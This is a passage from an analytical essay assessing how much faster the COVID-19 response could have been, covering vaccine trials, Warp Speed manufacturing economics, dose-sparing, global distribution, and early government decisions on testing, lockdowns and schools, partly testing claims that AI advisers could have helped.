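The effect on public trust is harder to estimate. Ninety days before authorization, 39% of people in YouGov's American polls intended to be vaccinated. The share was 36% in October and 41% when authorization came. People could see regulators insisting on full trials during this time, and the share might have been lower if regulators hadn't. An authorization on 1 November would have come two days before a presidential election in which the vaccine was already a political issue.

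According to epidemiological modeling, the United States would have had about 53,000 fewer deaths by July 2021 if vaccination had started 30 days earlier, and about 130,000 fewer if it had started 90 days earlier. If haste had made people trust the vaccines less and demand had fallen by 10%, starting 30 days earlier would have prevented about 40,000 deaths. These estimates depend heavily on how long protection is assumed to last, and the gain would be much smaller if the loss of trust continued past the summer. They still suggest that an extra month of vaccination would have been worth a modest, temporary loss of trust.

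### Testing the two-month claim

If Amodei's two months start with Moderna's first injection on 16 March, authorization would fall on 16 May. The first volunteer could not have had the second injection before 13 April or a full immune response before about 27 April. That leaves 19 days to expose people to the virus, count cases and make a decision.

A challenge trial would have fit only if the virus had been ready by 27 April. Researchers would have had to start in late March if set-up took 30 days, or in December 2019, before anyone had published the genome, if it took 120. An ordinary trial would have been even harder to fit in. At the rate in Pfizer's placebo group, there would have been about 38 cases per 10,000 people in 19 days, so even 30 placebo cases would have required some 16,000 volunteers, all injected on the first day. Half of them would have needed the vaccine, and Moderna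 had made a batch for only 45 people.

The claim is more plausible if the two months start with phase 3. If Pfizer had used twice as many sites and analyzed the data at 32 cases, and infections had held steady, it could have had an efficacy result after about 60 days, in late September. But that would have left no time for review within the two months, and many volunteers would have had only a few weeks of follow-up. Starting with phase 3 also changes Amodei's comparison, which counts nine months from the first injection.

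With the knowledge and factories of 2020, the trials and approval could plausibly have been shortened by about three months at most, from nine months to six. The saving would have come from a large trial at the end of May, a fast review, and either a challenge trial or a quick look at the first cases.

Biology accounts for roughly 84 of Moderna's 277 days, because phase 1 and phase 3 each required 28 days between injections and two weeks for the immune response.

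| Kind of delay | What it includes | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Two rounds of injections and immune response | 84 |
| Operational | Finishing phase 1, making trial doses, preparing sites, recruiting, waiting for cases | 161 |
| Discretionary | First efficacy result to authorization | 32 |

The boundaries are debatable, since some of the 32 days went to collecting data and preparing the application, and some of the 161 resulted from decisions not to spend more or run challenge trials. Still, the operational part is almost twice as long as the biological one and five times as long as the period critics of the FDA's review usually attack. More intelligence could have shortened it somewhat, for instance by predicting where infections would rise. But most of the proposals were already public, and they lacked a regulator willing to accept them or a funder willing to pay early. The largest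 saving, from starting the phase 3 trial in May, also required a factory that could make tens of thousands of doses by then.

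## Could more doses have reached people sooner?

When the United States authorized its first vaccines in December 2020, companies had enough doses ready to ship for only a small fraction of Americans. They had those doses only because they had started production months before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Economists call this at-risk manufacturing, because the doses, and perhaps the factory, are worthless if the trial fails.

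### How Operation Warp Speed worked

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. The departments of health and defense ran it jointly and aimed for 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. The government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO. D’Souza and Snyder's *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* puts the program's eventual cost at roughly $18 billion. Some of that came out of other public health budgets, including $6 billion meant for protective equipment and ventilators.

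Warp Speed backed six vaccines of three kinds, two of each. Moderna and Pfizer used mRNA. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca used a harmless virus to carry a gene into cells. Novavax and a Sanofi-GSK partnership made the viral protein and added a substance that strengthens the immune response.

Mixing technologies makes sense because similar vaccines tend to fail together. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) describes the model that a group of economists used to advise governments during 2020. In August 2020, they estimated a 90% chance that a COVID-19 vaccine was feasible at all. If it was, they gave a familiar technology an 80% chance of working against the virus, the particular variety of that technology another 80%, and a candidate already in phase 3 a 50% chance of clearing its own remaining hurdles, including manufacturing. Multiplying the four gives such a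 candidate a 29% chance of success.

If four such candidates succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.71⁴, or 75%. But three of the four leading candidates used inactivated virus, and D'Souza and Snyder report that this shared risk lowers the chance to 63%. Replacing one of the three with an mRNA vaccine raises it to 66%, even though the mRNA vaccine had only a 22% chance of success. A gain of three percentage points is valuable when a success is worth trillions of dollars.

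Governments also had to decide whether to reimburse companies for building factories or pay only for vaccines that worked. Suppose a factory costs $4 for each dose it can make. Under the second approach, a company with a 20% chance of success needs a promised price of at least $20 a dose to build, and one with a 5% chance needs $80. If the government wants both to build but can't tell which is which, it has to promise both $80. Reimbursing the $4 is much cheaper, but a company that risks none of its own money may pad its costs or pursue a hopeless project. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommended that governments cover most of the cost up front and pay the rest as a reward for success. Most Warp Speed contracts combined the two approaches. Pfizer accepted only a promise to buy doses and built its factories at its own risk.

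At-risk manufacturing saves time because companies build factories while trials are still running. It can save no more than the shorter of the construction and trial periods, so a factory that takes six months to prepare is ready six months sooner if the company starts at least six months before approval. Companies normally wait for approval, so large-scale vaccination begins at least six months after it. Ahuja and colleagues assume, more cautiously, that early investment saved three months. On that assumption, the United States would have had enough vaccine for 70% of its people by July 2021 instead of October, a gain they value at $390 billion. Only part of that gain is due to Warp Speed, because Pfizer would probably have built some capacity anyway.

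### What the factories ran short of

By 31 January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses in the United States, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March. Pfizer had delivered half of what it first projected for 2020. Pre-pandemic research had predicted that early capacity would fall short, according to *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world*.

Some shortages were of materials. The mRNA vaccines needed unusual lipids for their fatty particles, and nearly every manufacturer needed glass vials, filters and the sterile plastic bags that line bioreactors, the tanks in which biological products are made. One plant told GAO that it waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that used to ship within a week. There were also too few plants able to make vaccines and fill vials under sterile conditions, and too few people trained to run them. In response, Army engineers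 oversaw the expansion of plants, the State Department sped up visas for technicians who installed foreign equipment, and officials asked the military to lend 16 people for quality control at two sites.

The shortage of materials was the one that early funding could have relieved most easily. Lipids, bags and vials are industrial products, and their makers will expand production if someone guarantees them a buyer. Without a guarantee they hesitate, because demand may collapse after the emergency and they can't raise prices much during it without a public backlash. Orders placed in the spring of 2020 would have had most of a year to take effect. Pfizer argued that earlier investment in its supply chain could have sped up its expansion.

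Filling lines are harder to add. A government can pay a company to switch a line from another drug, but regulators have to approve each plant, and changing suppliers can require certifying the process again. Trained staff were probably the hardest to find quickly, since sterile production takes a long time to learn. A large payment in January 2021 would have done little to increase supply that winter.

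The government also used the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its orders ahead of those from a supplier's other customers. By December 2020 it had given priority to 18 supply contracts. This helped American plants, but giving one customer priority doesn't increase the supply of bags. In the spring of 2021, the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, complained that American priorities were holding up its materials.

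Some of the growth in supply came from better engineering. Pfizer cut the time to produce a batch from 110 days to 60 during 2020 and 2021, according to Asterisk. *The Race for COVID-19 Vaccines* reports that the world had made 11 billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021, enough to give two doses to about 70% of the world's population. The shortage was therefore mainly in the first several months.

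### What a course of vaccine was worth

*Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) estimated that capacity already in place was worth over $5,800 per course, while manufacturers were charging between $6 and $40.

They started with the International Monetary Fund's estimate that the pandemic was costing the world $500 billion a month in lost output, and doubled it to account for deaths, illness and lost schooling. They then assumed capacity for 3 billion vaccine courses a year, half available in January 2021 and the rest in April. In their model, vaccinating the first quarter of a country's people removes 40% to 60% of the harm, because the old and the most exposed are vaccinated first, and the harm ends once 70% are vaccinated. The benefit over 24 months is $17.4 trillion, or $5,800 per course of annual capacity.

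| Capacity (billion courses a year) | Total benefit ($ trillion) | Added by the last billion ($ trillion) | Months to vaccinate 70% of high-income countries | Months to vaccinate 70% of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 31.5 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 4.5 | 16.5 | 33.7 |
| 3 | 17.4 | 2.4 | 11.5 | 23.0 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 1.4 | 9.0 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 0.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

The $5,800 is the value of the capacity to make one course per year, and a factory that runs for nearly two years makes almost two courses with that capacity. The benefit is about $3,200 per person vaccinated when spread over the roughly 5.5 billion courses needed to reach 70% of the world. The $5,800 is also an average that includes the very valuable first courses. Someone deciding in early 2021 whether to build more capacity needed the value of the next billion courses, which Castillo and colleagues put at $989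 per course if the capacity arrived in April and $576 if it arrived in July. The lowest of these figures is more than 14 times the highest price.

The assumption that all harm ends once 70% of people are vaccinated now looks too generous, since the Delta and Omicron variants spread widely in countries above that level. Even without a vaccine, people would also have adapted or gained immunity from infection, so losses would probably not have continued at $1 trillion a month for two years. However, the monthly figure was deliberately low. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, an estimate for the United States by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers implies losses of about $3.5 trillion a month when extrapolated to the world.

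Actual production also differed from the model. In January and February 2021, factories ran at an annual rate of only 0.5 to 0.7 billion courses, less than half the rate the economists assumed, but over the whole year they made about twice as much as the model implies. Early in the year, extra capacity was therefore worth more than the estimate, and later it was worth less.

### Was ten times the money justified?

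Shulman suggested on 80,000 Hours that Warp Speed's budget could have been ten times larger, or about $180 billion. In the model of Ahuja and colleagues, benefits minus costs were highest when the US spent $170 per person on capacity, or about $55 billion, which is three times Warp Speed's budget. If capacity cost four times as much as they assumed, the best amount to spend rises to about $90 billion, five times the budget.

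Ten times the money would still have been far better than no program, because the expected benefits at the $55 billion level were about $300 billion. But most of the money beyond that level would have bought very little, because the first vaccine candidates and factories matter most. Worldwide, half of the best budget gives an expected benefit of $109 per person, compared with $137 for the full budget.

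Shulman's multiple looks about right globally. The model's best global budget was around $275 billion. Tabarrok, who worked on the estimates, guessed in Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021) that governments had spent "maybe $20 billion or so on vaccines", about a fourteenth of the model's budget.

These comparisons are rough. Warp Speed's budget also paid for trials and finished doses, while the model covers only capacity. The economists also assumed that treatments and other measures would halve the harm by the time a vaccine arrived, which they later called too optimistic. A less optimistic assumption would justify spending more. The largest uncertainty is whether factories could have expanded at all. Many people in the industry thought capacity had hard limits, although capacity at the end of 2020 was higher than early forecasts. If payments must rise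 by 3% to add 1% more capacity, the world gains only about half as much as it would if a 0.75% rise were enough.

The economists calculate that with the recommended investment, the United States could have vaccinated 70% of its people by March 2021, and the world could have reached 70% by October. With the actual investment, they expected the United States to reach 70% by July 2021 and the world by June 2022. They value the earlier vaccination at $167 billion for the United States and $1.14 trillion for the world. The American figure is probably too high, because by May refusal was limiting vaccination there more than supply was.

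In the same model, raising the US budget from half its optimal level to the full amount adds about $21 billion in expected benefits after costs. Halving each vaccine candidate's own risk of failure adds about $45 billion, partly because the government then needs to back less capacity. Better science or process engineering could therefore have been worth more than that doubling of the budget. It is much harder to say how much intelligence it would take to halve that risk, and failure in the model includes problems with factories and suppliers.

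### Making each dose go further

Planners could also have reached more people with the doses they had. When vaccine is scarce, giving one dose to everyone in a group protects more people than giving two doses to half of them, as long as one dose is more than half as effective as two. If two doses have 95% efficacy, a single dose needs more than 47.5%.

Pfizer's trial suggested that a single dose gave substantial protection. Efficacy between the first and second doses was 52%, including the days before the first could have taken effect, and British advisers estimated it at about 89% in the third week after the first dose. On 30 December 2020 the United Kingdom extended the gap between doses from three or four weeks to 12. One modeling study suggests that this reduced the country's COVID-19 deaths in 2021 by about 15%, according to Asterisk. Britain recorded around 75,000 COVID-19 deaths that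 year, so the longer gap would have prevented about 13,000 more. Other countries with shortages soon did the same.

The United States did not delay second doses. The FDA said that the trials had tested a gap of three or four weeks and that nobody knew how long one dose would protect. Some scientists also worried that millions of partly immune people would help resistant variants emerge. These concerns were reasonable, but keeping the shorter gap was also risky, because it left many older people with no protection during the worst winter of the pandemic.

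Smaller doses could also have stretched supply. Moderna's phase 2 trial compared 50 and 100 micrograms in 600 adults and found similar antibody levels, but the results came too late to change the phase 3 dose. Nurses could have given half doses from ordinary vials by drawing less liquid into the syringe, as they later did for Moderna's boosters. *Testing fractional doses of COVID-19 vaccines* lists a few practical questions that it says should be quick to answer, such as how many times a vial can safely be punctured. Researchers later tested smaller doses in many trials, but health authorities did not adopt them for adults' first courses.

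Pfizer and Moderna had signed contracts for at least 0.9 billion courses in 2021, so halving the dose would have added nearly another billion. Castillo and colleagues valued about that many courses at $576 billion to $989 billion. Some loss of efficacy would have reduced the benefit, but perhaps not by much. They calculated that a vaccine with 70% efficacy available immediately does as much good as one with 95% efficacy available two months later.

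By early 2021, economists and some doctors were publicly recommending both smaller doses and a longer gap between doses. Smaller doses mainly lacked evidence, because a manufacturer had no reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars testing a slightly weaker product that would let each customer buy less. A government that was already paying for phase 3 trials could have paid for an extra group of volunteers, but someone had to see the need by the summer of 2020. A good adviser could have done so. British and American authorities had the same trial data on the longer gap and made different decisions. Better judgment might have changed the American decision, but the FDA also had the power to refuse a longer gap.

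### From the factory to the arm

For the first few weeks of its rollout, the United States had more vaccine than it managed to use. Officials had promised 20 million vaccinations by the end of December 2020. By 30 December the states had received about 12 million doses and given about 3 million. At the start of February they had received about 50 million and given 32 million. By then Israel had given a first dose to about a third of its population.

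Warp Speed had spent seven months preparing factories, while the states received only a few hundred million dollars to prepare clinics. In late December, two weeks after the first injections, Congress approved nearly $9 billion for distribution. The states caught up quickly, and by mid-April Americans were receiving about 3 million doses a day. The delay was short, but it came when deaths were at their peak, and the vaccines had been expected for months.

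Supply was the bigger problem in the European Union. The European Commission negotiated for all 27 members and signed with Pfizer in November 2020, nearly four months after Britain and the United States. By the end of March 2021, nearly half of Britons had received a first dose, compared with about one in eight people in the EU. Shulman blames haggling over prices, and Ahuja and colleagues agree that the EU invested conservatively. But production problems explain part of the gap. AstraZeneca delivered about 30 million of the 120 million doses the EU expected in the first quarter, and Pfizer slowed its Belgian plant for several weeks to enlarge it. Earlier funding might have exposed such problems sooner, but it could not have guaranteed that a new process would work.

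Exports also mattered. The EU began requiring permits for vaccine exports at the end of January, but it had still sent 77 million doses abroad by late March. The United States exported almost none in that period. India suspended most exports that spring as its epidemic surged, weeks after Ahuja and colleagues had noted that most countries were still honoring their export contracts.

### COVAX and the poorer countries

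India's decision hurt poor countries most, because they depended heavily on the Serum Institute through COVAX, a scheme run by international health organizations to buy vaccines jointly and share them fairly, with donors paying for the poorer members. COVAX aimed to distribute 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered its billionth only in January 2022. It needed $6.4 billion before the end of 2020 to prepare manufacturing and did not get it in time, according to *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19*. By then rich countries had bought most of the early supply in advance.

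Rich countries had strong reasons to buy vaccines for themselves. In the model of Ahuja and colleagues, high-income countries gain $651 billion if each group of countries buys its own vaccine and $341 billion if a global program shares doses by population. Countries outside the rich world and the four largest emerging economies gain $41 billion under separate buying and $77 billion under sharing. The total gain is lower with sharing, $490 billion against $725 billion, largely because the model values a life in proportion to national income, so preventing a death in Burundi adds very little to the total. The figures explain how governments behaved, but they are a poor guide to how many lives each arrangement would save.

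More capacity would have eased the conflict without making rich countries wait. Raising capacity from 3 to 5 billion courses a year brings 70% coverage forward by 4 months in high-income countries and by nearly 9 months in the world as a whole, because poorer countries get their doses last.

By 2022 there were enough doses, but health services in many poor countries could not give them quickly. Some donated vaccine arrived close to its expiry date, and clinics lacked staff and cold storage. By June 2022, only 13% of people in low-income countries had completed a first course of vaccination.

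*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimates how many deaths vaccination prevented by fitting an epidemic model to deaths in 185 countries and territories, then running it again without vaccines. For December 2020 to December 2021, the estimate is 14.4 million deaths prevented using official death counts and 19.8 million using excess mortality. Both figures are probably too high, because the calculation assumes that people and governments would not have become more cautious in a worse epidemic.

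They also estimated how many more lives better supply to poorer countries would have saved. If every country in COVAX's subsidized group had met the scheme's target of vaccinating 20% of its people by the end of 2021, about 157,000 more people would have lived. Meeting the World Health Organization's 40% target would have saved about 599,000 and more than doubled the number of deaths prevented in low-income countries. These numbers are small next to the estimated 19.8 million deaths that vaccines prevented, partly because poor countries have young populations and many people there had already been infected. Both targets were also for the end of the year. Equal shares of doses from January would have protected old people in poor countries before Delta arrived, and probably saved more lives.

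### Planning, money and agreement

Better planning could have prevented the slow American start, the lack of evidence on smaller doses and some of the shortages of materials. Preventing each would have cost little compared with Warp Speed's budget, but someone had to act by the middle of 2020. More intelligence could have helped a great deal, because the decisions mostly depended on anticipating the next step.

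The shortage of factories is a different case because economists had calculated by August 2020 that governments should build far more capacity, and governments still built less. An adviser with the same calculations and a better track record might have persuaded governments to build more, but they would have had to commit tens of billions of dollars to vaccines that could fail.

To get doses sooner, poor countries would have needed both money and an agreement to share. Rich governments knew that other countries were waiting, but they put their own citizens first. A treaty on exports, or a COVAX that had its money by the summer of 2020, might have worked for a while. India's halt to vaccine exports during its worst wave suggests that a government under enough pressure will break almost any promise to share, so factories in more countries would have been safer protection.

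## What governments knew and when they acted

Until December 2020, almost nobody outside a trial could get a vaccine, so the number of deaths depended on how soon governments noticed the virus, how well they could test for it, and what they asked people to do. Shulman's case for AI advisers relies heavily on this period. Better advice could have saved many lives if leaders lacked a good forecast. But if they had one and did nothing, an adviser would have needed to change what they wanted or were able to do.

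### China's first three weeks

Doctors in Wuhan had strong evidence of a SARS-like virus by 30 December 2019. That day, the head of the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital received a laboratory report, and her colleague Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warned former classmates in a private chat. Police reprimanded him on 3 January. The city had announced 27 cases of pneumonia on 31 December, but it reported no new cases for most of the first half of January, while the city and provincial assemblies held their annual meetings.

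After SARS, China built a system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to Beijing, but local officials in Wuhan told hospitals to clear such reports with them first. National leaders were also slow to warn the public. According to documents later obtained by the Associated Press, the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in a closed teleconference on 14 January that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS. The public learned on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and Wuhan locked down three days later.

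Vaccine designers could have started about six days earlier if the virus's genome had been published as soon as it was sequenced. Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai had a complete sequence by 5 January. A colleague in Australia posted it on 11 January, before Zhang had official permission, and the authorities closed the laboratory the next day for "rectification".

A modeling team at the University of Southampton estimated that acting one week earlier would have cut cases in China by 66%, and three weeks earlier by 95%. In early January, Shulman's advisers might have helped national leaders work out what local officials were not reporting. They would have helped less after 14 January, because by then the leaders knew enough to be alarmed and still waited six days to tell the public.

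### The American test

The United States and South Korea each confirmed their first case on 20 January. By then German scientists had published a working test, and the World Health Organization was preparing to send kits based on it to countries that needed them. The CDC designed its own test, as it had in earlier outbreaks. In late January it made two kinds of kit, according to the *Summary of the Findings* (2020) of an investigation by the US health department's Office of the General Counsel. The CDC used the first kind itself, on samples sent to Atlanta, and made the second for state and local public health laboratories.

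This type of test makes many copies of chosen stretches of the virus's genetic material, and a fluorescent probe lights up if a stretch is present. The CDC's kit tested for three stretches, each with its own probe. Each laboratory first had to try the kit on a virus-free control sample, in which no probe should light up. The CDC began shipping kits on 5 February, and within days several laboratories reported that two of the probes, N1 and N3, were lighting up in the control, according to SciTechDaily. HuffPost put the number at 24 of 26 laboratories. CDC researchers later blamed contamination for the N1 fault, while N3 had a design flaw that let parts of the kit react with one another.

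The CDC had a warning about its COVID-19 test kits before most laboratories did. On 6 February, one of its scientists ran a final check and found a high failure rate, but officials decided not to recall the kits, according to an internal review described in KQED's *CDC Report*. In all, the agency sent thousands of faulty tests to 48 public health laboratories, BuzzFeed News reports.

One bad kit would have mattered much less if other laboratories could have used their own tests. American laboratories could ordinarily develop a test and use it on patients without asking the FDA. Once the health secretary issued an emergency declaration for COVID-19 tests on 4 February, however, the FDA required an emergency authorization for each one, under a procedure meant to speed up new products. Alex Greninger, a virologist at the University of Washington, emailed an application in February and learned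 that he also had to mail a copy on a disc. The FDA then asked him to show that his test didn't react to the SARS and MERS viruses, although samples of them were very hard to get.

Helen Chu, who ran a flu study in the same city, had hundreds of nasal swabs in storage. On 25 February her team tested some of them without permission and found the virus in a local teenager who had not traveled. Officials told the team to stop because the laboratory lacked certification to diagnose patients and the volunteers had not agreed to this use of their samples. On 26 February the CDC let laboratories use its kit without the N3 probe. Three days later the FDA allowed certified laboratories to use tests they had checked themselves and to apply for authorization afterward.

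On 27 January, when South Korea had four confirmed cases, its health officials called representatives of about 20 companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station, asked them to develop a test and promised to approve it quickly. They could promise this because the government had created an emergency approval procedure for tests after MERS killed 38 people in the country in 2015.

| | South Korea | United States |
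|---|---|---|
| First confirmed case | 20 January | 20 January |
| First emergency authorization of a test kit | 4 February, to a private company | 4 February, to the CDC |
| Laboratories outside the public health system begin testing widely | from 7 February | after 29 February |
| People tested by the end of February | more than 90,000 | fewer than 500 by the CDC's count |

The American agencies had prepared for a problem like this. Since February 2019, the FDA, the CDC and the agency that certifies laboratories had belonged to a joint task force on emergency testing, and COVID-19 was its first emergency, according to HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general. *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure*, a later HHS OIG audit, notes that the CDC had a working kit within two months of the genome's release; South Korea had one in 24 days.

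### When Britain locked down

Britain had some of the world's best epidemic modelers, and they raised the alarm early. In January 2020 Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh, emailed Scotland's chief medical officer about what he and his colleagues expected, and received a polite assurance that everything was under control. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, all four UK governments knew that up to 80% of people could be infected in the reasonable worst case. The Inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, calls February 2020 "a lost month".

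A worst-case estimate does not show how far a virus has already spread. According to the BBC's summary of the findings, the attempt to contain the virus had failed by 12 March, but the government's scientific advisers didn't recommend a change because they didn't know how widespread it was. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, also did not want Britain to be the first country to give up on containment.

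This ignorance came mainly from a shortage of tests. The Inquiry's report on testing (2026) found that a failure to expand testing had left the government "effectively blind", according to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*. Scientists had an effective test by mid-January, but Britain could process so few samples that it abandoned community testing and contact tracing in March. Around the same time, hospitals discharged about 25,000 patients, most of them untested, to care homes (Marsden, 2026, *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care*).

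An analyst could still have estimated the number of infections from the deaths. If 1% of infected people die, about 20 days after infection, then ten deaths imply about 1,000 infections 20 days earlier. If infections double every four days, those 1,000 would have grown to 32,000 by the time of the deaths. Britain had reported ten deaths by 12 March, when the government's chief scientific adviser said that between 5,000 and 10,000 people were probably infected. Ten deaths is a small sample, and nobody knew the fatality rate or the doubling time well. But the calculation needs no extra tests, and several people published versions of it that week. More intelligence, or more attention to the intelligence available, could have brought the decision forward by some days.

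The UK government advised people to isolate when ill and to avoid social contact on 16 March 2020, and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), a mandatory lockdown a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020.

That figure comes from a model by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London. They reconstructed the epidemic from data on deaths, hospital patients and infections, then simulated it with earlier restrictions. First-wave deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600 in the simulation (range 15,900 to 38,400), so acting earlier might have prevented between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths.

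Critics attacked both the number and the certainty with which the Inquiry presented it. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford researchers, complained that the Inquiry had treated speculative modeling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. The Office for Statistics Regulation partly agreed. In a letter to the Inquiry, it objected to a summary stating that modeling had "established" the result (*Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*). Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, conceded that the word was too definitive but stood by the finding that lockdown should have come a week earlier (*Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*).

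The regulator's more important point was that the model moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, as well as the compulsory ones. Neil Ferguson, who gave the Inquiry the estimate, confirmed this. The 23,000 is therefore the estimated benefit of taking all the measures a week sooner, and it doesn't show how much the legal order added. The voluntary measures may have done much to reduce infections. Simon Wood, a statistician at Edinburgh, used death records to estimate when the people who died had caught the virus, and concluded that infections were probably already falling before 23 March.

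An article in UnHerd (2025) goes further and cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced deaths by only about 3%. But that analysis compares lockdowns with milder policies, not with doing nothing, and its result depends heavily on which studies it includes. It is weak evidence on whether acting sooner saves lives when infections are doubling every few days.

Others doubt that the restrictions were worth their cost. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) starts from the half a million British deaths that Ferguson's team predicted under minimal restrictions. Subtracting the recorded deaths leaves about 300,000 people potentially saved, each with around ten years left to live. Britain's health service normally pays up to £30,000 for a year of life, so those years would be worth up to £90 billion. Official estimates of the government's pandemic spending range from £310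 billion to £410 billion. Some of that spending, and much of the economic damage, would have occurred without a lockdown because frightened people stay at home. The argument is also stronger against long restrictions than early ones, since a government that acts early may be able to lift them sooner.

Ignorance does less to explain why British ministers acted late in autumn 2020, because they had better information than in March. By September Britain was testing over 200,000 people a day and running a random survey of infections. On 21 September the government's scientific advisers recommended considering a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, but England did not lock down until 5 November, 45 days later. Wales waited 18 days after similar advice, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, while Scotland imposed strict local measures quickly and avoided a nationwide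 lockdown that autumn.

### How the virus traveled

For most of 2020, health agencies told people to wash their hands, clean surfaces and stay a meter or two apart. This advice assumed that the virus traveled mostly in droplets that soon fall to the ground. On 28 March the World Health Organization said on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne.

Physicists had long known that a small sphere falls through still air at a speed proportional to the square of its diameter. A droplet 100 micrometers across takes about 5 seconds to fall 1.5 meters from a person's mouth, one of 20 micrometers takes about two minutes, and one of 5 micrometers takes about half an hour. Even a weak draft can carry the two smaller droplets across a room. Yet official guidance treated everything above 5 micrometers as a droplet that falls nearby. Linsey Marr and other scientists, working with historians, later traced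 this limit to a mistake by earlier writers. Five micrometers is roughly the size below which particles reach the depths of the lungs, where tuberculosis bacteria must land to cause infection, and those writers had taken it for the size below which particles float.

Outbreaks also provided early evidence of airborne spread. On 10 March 2020, 61 members of a choir in Washington State rehearsed, one of them ill, and 52 of the others became confirmed or probable cases. In July, 239 scientists publicly asked health authorities to recognize airborne spread. Britain's slogan that September was still "Hands, Face, Space". Posters reproduced in Hallett (2025), *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, show that the government added "Fresh Air" only in March 2021.

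Japan drew a better conclusion from similar evidence. Its investigators looked for places where one person had infected many and found that most were closed and crowded. By March 2020, without having to settle the argument about particle sizes, they were advising people to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close contact.

Part of the delay elsewhere was institutional. The committee advising the World Health Organization consisted largely of specialists in hospital infections, who wanted stronger proof before changing their guidance. Calling the virus airborne would also have implied that every nurse needed a close-fitting respirator, just as hospitals were running out of them. Soumya Swaminathan, the organization's chief scientist, said when she left in 2022 that it should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier.

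Nobody has a good estimate of how many lives earlier recognition of airborne spread would have saved. A study of more than 10,000 classrooms in the Italian region of Marche found that mechanical ventilation was associated with at least 74% fewer infections among pupils, but only about 300 of the classrooms had it, and those schools may have differed in other ways. Still, opening windows and moving gatherings outdoors would have cost very little, and no law prohibited either.

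### Closing the schools

By April 2020 about 1.6 billion pupils were out of school. Closing schools in March was a reasonable precaution, because children spread influenza readily and nobody yet knew whether they spread the new virus as readily. Doctors soon learned that the virus rarely made children seriously ill. Denmark reopened schools for younger children on 15 April, and infections there kept falling.

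Sweden provided some of the best evidence that open schools put adults, mostly staff, at risk of infection. It kept schools open for pupils up to about 16 and moved older ones to online lessons, so Jonas Vlachos and colleagues could compare the two groups. Parents whose child attended an open school had 17% higher odds of infection than parents of slightly older children who were learning at home. Teachers in open schools had twice the odds of teachers who taught online.

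The harms of school closures were also becoming clear. Per Engzell, Arun Frey and Mark Verhagen studied Dutch pupils tested just before and just after an eight-week closure. The pupils lost about a fifth of a school year's learning, roughly the length of the closure, which means they made almost no progress at home. The loss was up to 60% larger among children of less educated parents, even though the Netherlands has excellent internet access.

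British governments first closed schools without seriously examining the harm this would do, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. England's primary schools reopened after Christmas on 4 January 2021, and the government closed them again the next day. In the United States, researchers found that a school district's decision to reopen in the autumn of 2020 depended more on which party its voters supported and the strength of its teachers' union than on local infections. Better evidence would have changed little where officials were responding to these political pressures.

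An adviser could have told governments sooner how much harm school closures would do, and perhaps designed cheap studies like the Swedish one in advance. But governments would still have had to decide how much schooling children should lose to reduce the risk to teachers. Children bore most of the harm from closures and could not vote.

### Four countries and the same science

In January 2020, Taiwan, South Korea, Britain and the United States all had access to the same viral genome and research papers, but their COVID-19 deaths per capita that year differed by a factor of up to several thousand.

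| | First confirmed case | Early border policy | Confirmed deaths per million in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 21 January | Checked passengers from Wuhan from 31 December | 0.3 |
| South Korea | 20 January | Barred travelers from Hubei, Wuhan's province, from 4 February | 18 |
| United Kingdom | 31 January | Asked some travelers to isolate | about 1,100 |
| United States | 20 January | Barred most foreigners coming from China from 2 February | about 1,050 |

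Taiwan's officials acted on 31 December after reading a doctor's message from Wuhan online. Taiwan also rationed masks, required travelers to quarantine, and used their phones' locations to check that they complied. Experts elsewhere knew of these methods. Differences in published science therefore can't explain why countries' outcomes differed, which supports the view that institutions limited the response.

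The comparison has serious limits. Taiwan is an island, and South Korea's only land border is closed. Both had recently suffered from SARS or MERS, so their officials had rehearsed for an outbreak and their public accepted masks. South Korea was also lucky that more than half of its early cases were members of one religious group, because investigators could work from the group's membership list.

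About 6.8 million people arrived in Britain by air in February 2020, according to LBC. Hallett suggests that suspending flights from China that month could have bought time. But geneticists later traced most of the early infections brought into Britain to Spain, France and Italy, and very few to China, so a ban on flights from China alone would probably have achieved little.

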